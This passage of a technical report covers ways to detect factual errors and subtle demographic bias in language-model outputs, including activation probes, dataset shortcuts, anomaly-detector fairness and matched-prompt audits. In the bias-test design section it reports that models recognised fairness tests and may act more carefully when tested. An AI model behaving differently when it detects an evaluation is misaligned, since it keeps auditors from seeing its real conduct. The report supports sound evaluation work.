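(1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score

λ was chosen on a separate set of labelled answers. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.845, and adding the 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. The larger Llama's probe reached 0.874 without the original model's activations, so someone without access to those activations could use this method with a separate open model.

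The second model would need the relevant fact. General models may well be able to match a chemical symbol to its element, but none can reliably give the retailer's deadline for headphones unless the policy is in its training data or its prompt.

### Detectors that learn the dataset

Supervised probes can also learn shortcuts. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found one in RAGTruth, which combines three tasks: answering questions, summarising articles and turning structured data into prose. Human annotators found errors in 86% of LLaMA-2 7B's responses on the data task, compared with 52% for questions and 46% for summaries.

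Dubanowska and colleagues built a classifier that marks every answer on the data task as false and every other answer as correct. Its AUROC was 0.712, compared with 0.704 for SAPLMA and 0.733 to 0.746 for two versions of ReDeEP, a detector that uses the model's attention to the supplied documents. A detector could therefore score nearly as well as these just by recognising the type of task. To check that the model's activations contain this information, they trained a simple probe to identify the data task, and it did so perfectly.

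The scores were lower within individual tasks. A logistic regression on the activations had an AUROC of 0.80 over the whole dataset but 0.64 to 0.69 within each task. The within-task scores are still better than guessing, and better than nearly all of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results on the same dataset. One possible reason is that LLaMA-2 7B was processing its own answers here, while Llama-3.3-70B was processing other models' answers.

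Detectors trained on one dataset did little or no better than chance on another. Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a collection of questions about encyclopaedia passages. A logistic regression, a random forest, a classifier on sparse autoencoder features, SAPLMA and ReDeEP all had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found the same problem with DRIFT, which had an AUROC of 0.52 on RAGTruth after training on HaluBench, and 0.31 on HaluBench after training on RAGTruth.

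A probe could learn the same shortcut from the retailer's letters. If most of the wrong deadlines are in letters about electronics, the probe can score well by flagging every such letter. To check for this, the retailer should calculate the AUROC separately for each product type and hold back at least one type from training. A one-class detector has no labels from which to learn this shortcut, but its score can still be misleadingly high on a dataset that mixes tasks. If the data task looks unusual and also contains more errors, a detector that recognises only the unusual task will appear to find errors.

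### What activations add to the text

Even when a probe detects real errors, a method that doesn't use activations might find the same ones. Li, Ma and Wang tested this by training two classifiers. One used everything available when a model answers except activations: the prompt, the answer's text, length and format, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. The other added activations. Both were trained on labelled errors, so neither is a one-class detector.

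The experiments covered two kinds of cybersecurity questions and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the open-ended task, the model had to give the catalogue code for an attack technique or software weakness. Adding activations raised the AUROC for Llama from 0.971 to 0.975 on this task and from 0.769 to 0.808 on multiple-choice questions.

The first gain was small partly because a classifier given only the codes already reached 0.983 on Qwen's answers, which left little room for improvement. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained a code missing from the catalogue, so a real code for the wrong technique passed as correct. The headphones answer is more like that kind of error, because 30 days is a real deadline for another product.

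The second gain from activations appeared to be 0.060 instead of 0.039 when the baseline included only the option Llama chose and not its full explanation. A detector's own AUROC therefore does not show how useful its activations are. On the open-ended task, activations alone reached 0.915 for Llama, but adding them to the baseline changed little.

Before paying for access to activations, the retailer should build the best detector it can from letters, token probabilities and repeated answers, and then measure how many more errors a detector catches with activations. Li, Ma and Wang studied only two fairly small models and one subject, so the gain could be larger for refund letters. They also did not test whether an autoencoder can detect errors that the supervised baseline has no labels for, and the gain could be larger there too.

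### Checking sources and labelling errors

The most reliable addition for the retailer is a comparison with its returns policy. A program can extract the product and the deadline from each letter and check them against a table. The headphones letter gives 30 days for electronics, but the table lists 14, so the program flags the letter. This works whether the mistake is rare or appears in every past letter, and after a policy change the retailer only has to update the table.

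This check fails if the program extracts the wrong product, the table is out of date, or the letter makes a claim the table does not cover. Many of a retailer's rules are also written in prose, such as an exception for opened headphones, and a second language model can check these by reading the letter alongside the relevant part of the policy. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend detectors that highlight the incorrect part of an answer, and they point to text classifiers that already do so. A clerk could then check one sentence instead of the whole letter.

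Labelled errors help detectors when there is no source to check an output against. Karbasi and colleagues proved that labelled false statements make detection possible in cases where true statements alone do not. In practice, a probe may not need many labelled errors. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that the probes SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best results on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled answers, about half of them false.

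Finding 125 false answers can still take a long time. If 0.5% of letters contain a factual error, staff would have to read about 25,000 randomly chosen letters, which would take 417 hours at one minute each. The retailer can automate much of this labelling by running its model on thousands of questions about products in the policy table, recording the activations, and using the program to mark each deadline as right or wrong. The model makes these mistakes itself, so they don't raise the doubts that artificially altered letters do.

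A probe trained on these labels could score letters that the program cannot check, such as replies about a product missing from the table. This kind of transfer to new material failed between RAGTruth and SQuAD, so the retailer should first leave some products out of training and test the probe on them. If the AUROC on those products is close to 0.5, the retailer should send staff the letters that the program cannot check instead of relying on the probe.

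## Why subtle bias escapes, and how to test for it

Checking a letter about headphones against the returns policy can show that the letter is wrong. Subtle bias is a pattern across many letters, so no document can show it in a single one. An anomaly detector may miss the pattern because each letter looks normal, or because the normal examples it was trained on already contained the pattern. The detector can itself be biased if it raises more false alarms for some groups than for others.

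Apparently no one has published a test of an autoencoder or adversarial discriminator on subtle bias in a language model's outputs. For example, none of the eight text collections that Li and colleagues used compares groups of people. The closest evidence comes from audits of language models and from studies of detectors for images and machine-written text.

### Every letter looks normal

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 reference letters for men and 1,000 for women with equivalent records. It uses the word "brilliant" in 30% of the men's letters and 20% of the women's. Reference letters with and without the word are both common, so no letter gets a high anomaly score for including or omitting it.

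A two-proportion test compares the letters as sets. It divides the gap between the two shares by the gap that chance would typically produce. Across all 2,000 letters, 25% contain the word, so the typical gap is

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.0194

and z = 0.10 / 0.0194, or about 5.2. If the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a million times. With only 100 letters per group, the same percentages would give a z of 1.6, which could easily be chance.

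A single letter contains almost no information about the bias. Someone who guessed "man" for every letter with "brilliant" and "woman" for every other letter would be right 55% of the time. Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't help, because the detector would then flag more letters about both men and women without comparing the two groups.

Researchers have found such patterns in real outputs. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) found that models describe men and women in different words and styles in reference letters, even when given detailed information about the person. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, ran a more controlled test on the care records of 617 older people in London. He made a gender-swapped version of each record, then had four models summarise both versions at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616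 summaries.

Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women, while Google's Gemma showed many, including in how often it used certain words.

| Word | Uses in women's summaries | Uses in men's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| disabled | 1 | 18 |

Gemma tended to write that "the text describes" a woman's care needs but that a man "has" care needs. It more often described women as managing well despite their impairments. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only health complications. Both summaries were accurate, so checking each for false statements would not reveal the difference. Rickman also searched for invented diagnoses and found only 18 in about 1.6 million opportunities, which suggests Gemma mostly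 left details out of the women's summaries. A care manager who relies on these summaries might conclude that the man needs more help.

A test can also compare the outputs with outside figures. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* describes 15,000 simulated patients that GPT-4 wrote for 15 heart conditions. Compared with US patient data, men were over-represented in 14 of the conditions, by an average of 30%. Each simulated patient could be plausible on its own, since both men and women get these conditions.

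Not every model or task shows a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models judged job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients whose names suggested different races and genders. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. However, the study measured ratings, decisions and rankings, so it does not show whether these models describe people differently in longer texts.

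Overt abuse differs from subtle bias because a single slur can be unusual enough to flag, at least when the rest of the text is polite. But in Cao and colleagues' tests on social media posts, the embeddings of hateful and offensive posts were scattered among those of ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that hostility often depends on sarcasm, cultural references or the rest of the conversation, which an embedding of one post may not capture.

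### When the normal set is biased

If the 2,000 reference letters form the normal set, the detector learns to treat the gap between letters for men and letters for women as typical. Suppose the detector is given each person's gender and learns exactly how often "brilliant" appears for each. The word appears in 20% of letters for women. With −log p as the anomaly score, a woman's letter scores 1.61 if it contains the word and 0.22 if it does not, so the average is 0.50.

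If the developers fix the bias so that 30% of women's letters contain "brilliant", the average score of women's letters rises to 0.64, so the detector scores the corrected model as more anomalous than the biased one. If a generator copies the gap, its discriminator does not learn to reject it either.

Replacing the model's letters with letters written by people may not remove the bias. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (Wang, Clark and Peña, 2026) describes earlier audits of how human librarians answered enquiries. In a 2006 study by Shachaf and Horowitz, librarians gave less complete and less courteous answers to people with African American or Arab-sounding names. A 2023 study by Vladoiu and colleagues found largely equal service, with some differences between groups. The retailer would therefore have to test its staff's old letters for bias before treating them as a fair standard.

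The embedding model can introduce bias too. *Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection* (2025) warns that many detectors build on the same few general-purpose models, such as BERT, and may inherit their biases. A balanced set of letters does not correct an embedding model that represents one group's names or dialect differently from another's.

### False alarms that fall on one group

Suppose the retailer's model answers customers in their own dialect, and 95% of normal letters are in one dialect and 5% in another. The detector wrongly flags 1% of normal letters in the common dialect and 21% in the rare one. Its overall false alarm rate is

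0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%

which may look acceptable. But among 10,000 normal letters, 95 of the false alarms are in the common dialect and 105 in the rare one. Customers who write in the rare dialect receive 5% of the letters and more than half of the false alarms. If staff hold flagged letters for checking, these customers also wait longer for their refunds.

An autoencoder can produce this gap without any information about who the customers are, because a short code tends to leave out the features of rare letters.

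Livanos and Davidson (2024), in *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, measured such gaps in two collections containing 63,233 face images. They tested an autoencoder and DeepSVDD, which scores each image by its distance from a fixed centre. For each of 111 labels, such as "beard" or "grey hair", they calculated the share of images flagged among faces with the label and among all other faces, then divided the larger share by the smaller, so a ratio of 1 means both groups were flagged at the same rate.

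More than 70% of the ratios were below 1.2, but some were much higher. On a collection of celebrity photographs, the autoencoder flagged people with beards at 3.2 times the rate of other people, while DeepSVDD's ratio was 1.3. For grey hair, the autoencoder's ratio was 1.1 and DeepSVDD's was 2.4. Testing one detector therefore gives little information about which groups another will flag. The ratio counts all alarms, so it does not by itself show how many were false.

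In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) studied how the normal set affects these gaps. They trained 1,560 detectors on chest X-rays of healthy patients and tested them on X-rays of both healthy and diseased patients. Their main detector was an autoencoder. They varied each group's share of the training set from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of images constant.

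As a group's share of the training data fell, its anomaly scores and false alarm rate rose. Detection performance for a group changed almost linearly with its share (the average correlations were 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race). Equal shares did not always give equal performance. On one dataset with equal numbers of men and women, the performance score was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. Performance was most equal when women made up 70% of the training set on one dataset, 80% on another and 100% on the third.

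Meissen and colleagues also show why the retailer should not rely on a separate AUROC for each group. Suppose every letter in the rare dialect, good or bad, scores 0.3 higher than it would in the common dialect. The AUROC within the rare dialect does not change, because the letters keep the same order. But if the retailer uses one threshold for everyone, more normal letters in the rare dialect trigger false alarms. Their score captures this increase by combining the catch rate for the whole population with the false alarm rate for one group, at every threshold.

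The best-known evidence on text is Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' test of seven detectors of machine-written essays, described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The detectors were almost always right about 88 essays by American schoolchildren, but on average they wrongly labelled 61% of 91 English essays from a Chinese educational forum as machine-written. Of the 91 essays, 18 were misjudged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. Those 18 had unusually low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their words.

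A newer study, *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026), found a smaller problem that depends on the language. It tested three kinds of detector on Czech essays and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. Their essays were harder to predict than native writers' essays, probably because grammar and spelling errors outweighed the effect of a limited vocabulary. The study also ran a current commercial detector on the English essays from the earlier test, and it wrongly flagged 23.1% of the non-native essays and none of the American ones. The detector's scores were almost unrelated to predictability, so something else must explain the gap. Language background may not explain all of it, because the two sets of English essays also differ in the writers' ages and the tasks they were set.

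Such a comparison can easily mislead. A detector that Al Ali and colleagues trained themselves wrongly flagged 48% of the non-native Czech essays and 28% of comparable native ones, which looked like bias. But the native essays contained a special space character that the detector apparently associated with human writing. After the researchers replaced it with an ordinary space, the detector wrongly flagged 58% of the native essays.

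The retailer could reduce the detector's own bias by setting a separate threshold for each dialect, as it could for each cluster, if it can identify the dialect. *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) instead uses an adversarial network to remove group information from the detector's representation, and reports only a marginal loss of AUROC. Neither approach would help the detector find the gap in the use of "brilliant", because equalizing false alarm rates does not make the detector compare the two sets of letters.

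### Comparing matched prompts

To find that gap, the retailer has to compare the groups directly. It can do so as follows.

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they suggest. For example, the same customer asks to return the same headphones two days late, under two different names.
2. Send each prompt in a separate conversation and collect the answers. Remove names, titles and pronouns, which would otherwise reveal the group.
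3. Train a classifier on some of the pairs to tell which group each answer was for.
4. Test the classifier on the remaining pairs. If its accuracy is higher than chance can explain, the model answers the two groups differently.
5. Find out which words or decisions differ, and ask people whether the difference is justified.

The classifier in step 3 is a discriminator with a different comparison. It separates letters about men from letters about women instead of real letters from fakes, so it needs no generator. If a(x) and b(x) are the probabilities of a letter x in the two sets, the best discriminator gives

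D*(x) = a(x) / (a(x) + b(x))

If the only difference is how often "brilliant" appears, this is 0.3/0.5 = 0.60 for a letter with the word and 0.7/1.5 = 0.47 for one without it. Neither value would justify an alarm about a single letter, so the evidence comes from the classifier's accuracy over many letters. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere is useless as an anomaly detector, but in this test that is the expected result if the language model treats both groups alike.

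Suppose the retailer trains a classifier on half of the reference letters and tests it on the other 1,000. If the classifier has learned to use "brilliant", it gets about 550 right, compared with 500 for guessing. The standard deviation of correct guesses is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 15.8, so z is 3.2. Testing the word directly gave a z of 5.2, but that required knowing which word to count. Testing on separate letters is essential, because a large classifier can memorise its training letters and appear perfect on them.

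This calculation assumes the answers are independent, but two answers to the same request may resemble each other. The retailer should therefore keep each pair together when it divides the data. It can then swap the group labels within randomly chosen test pairs, recalculate the accuracy, and repeat this thousands of times. If the accuracy with the original labels is higher than in 99% of these trials, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

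Wang and colleagues used this approach to test three small open models as library assistants. They sent the models matching types of enquiry under names chosen to suggest the sender's sex and race, and collected 2,500 answers from each model for academic libraries and 2,500 for public ones. They applied three types of classifier to the 50 most frequent content words in the answers, training each classifier on four runs of 500 answers and testing it on the fifth, until each run had been the test set. Because they ran nine tests for each combination of library type and characteristic, they required a p-value below 0.05/9, or 0.0056.

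No classifier could identify race significantly better than chance. Classifiers could detect sex only in Llama 3.1's answers for academic libraries, where two of the three reached 53.6% and 55.8% accuracy. The main clue was the greeting, as Llama began with "Dear" and the person's name in 66.1% of answers to women and 48.4% of answers to men.

### Designing a test that can find bias

Whether a test finds bias can depend on the prompts. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) compared how 11 models assigned priority to 15 pairs of emergency calls. In the six pairs that described violence in progress, the group mentioned made almost no difference. All the measured bias came from the other nine, which had no signs of a threat. For the retailer, a customer who is two days late is a better test than one well within the deadline, because the model has to choose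 whether to offer a voucher instead of giving an answer the policy already determines.

The two groups must also get the same requests. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's experiments, the groups had received different applications, and an apparent racial gap of 0.32 shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared judgements of the same ones. When a model ranks several people together, the order in which they are listed also affects the ranking. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect in the study.

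Models may also recognise a test and behave more carefully than usual. When the same application appeared under several names side by side, the models identified the request as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of their explanations. When the applications varied in quality, the figure fell to 2%. The retailer's prompts should therefore look like ordinary messages from customers.

The tools that measure the answers can also be biased. Rickman planned to use three programs that score how positive a text is, but one gave significantly different scores to the same care records when only the gender changed. He excluded it because any bias it measured in the summaries might have come from the program itself.

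If a test finds no bias, the retailer should check how small a bias the test can detect. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to their data and measured one of 0.50 ranking places as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. The retailer could add a voucher to an extra 10% of one group's answers and check whether its test detects the difference. Unusable outputs can also hide bias. In *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, two small models seemed less biased than others when writing patient records, mainly because many of their records were invalid.

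The retailer may not know which groups to compare. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a tool that needs no group labels. The tool uses one part of the data to find clusters of cases with different outcomes, and another part to test whether the differences are statistically significant. The retailer could look for clusters of customers who rarely get vouchers, then have staff find out what those customers have in common.

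### Deciding whether a difference is unfair

A statistically significant result shows that the answers differ, but it doesn't show that the difference is unjustified. Llama's more frequent use of "Dear" for women may be harmless, or it may reflect an assumption about how to address them. Wang and colleagues recommend that librarians and community members make this judgement. Gemma's omission of women's illnesses is more serious because the summaries can affect who receives care. Other differences may be appropriate, such as medical advice that depends on a patient's sex.

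Similar wording does not guarantee equal service. Wang and colleagues point out that their classifiers compare word use and can therefore miss differences in accuracy or in the quality of recommended sources. The retailer should also compare outcomes, such as the share of letters with a wrong deadline and the share that offer a voucher. If it compared 200 matched answers per group and found voucher offers in 40% of one group's answers and 25% of the other's, the two-proportion test would give a z of 3.2. Since the customers' circumstances were identical, the retailer would have to justify offering vouchers at different rates based on their names.
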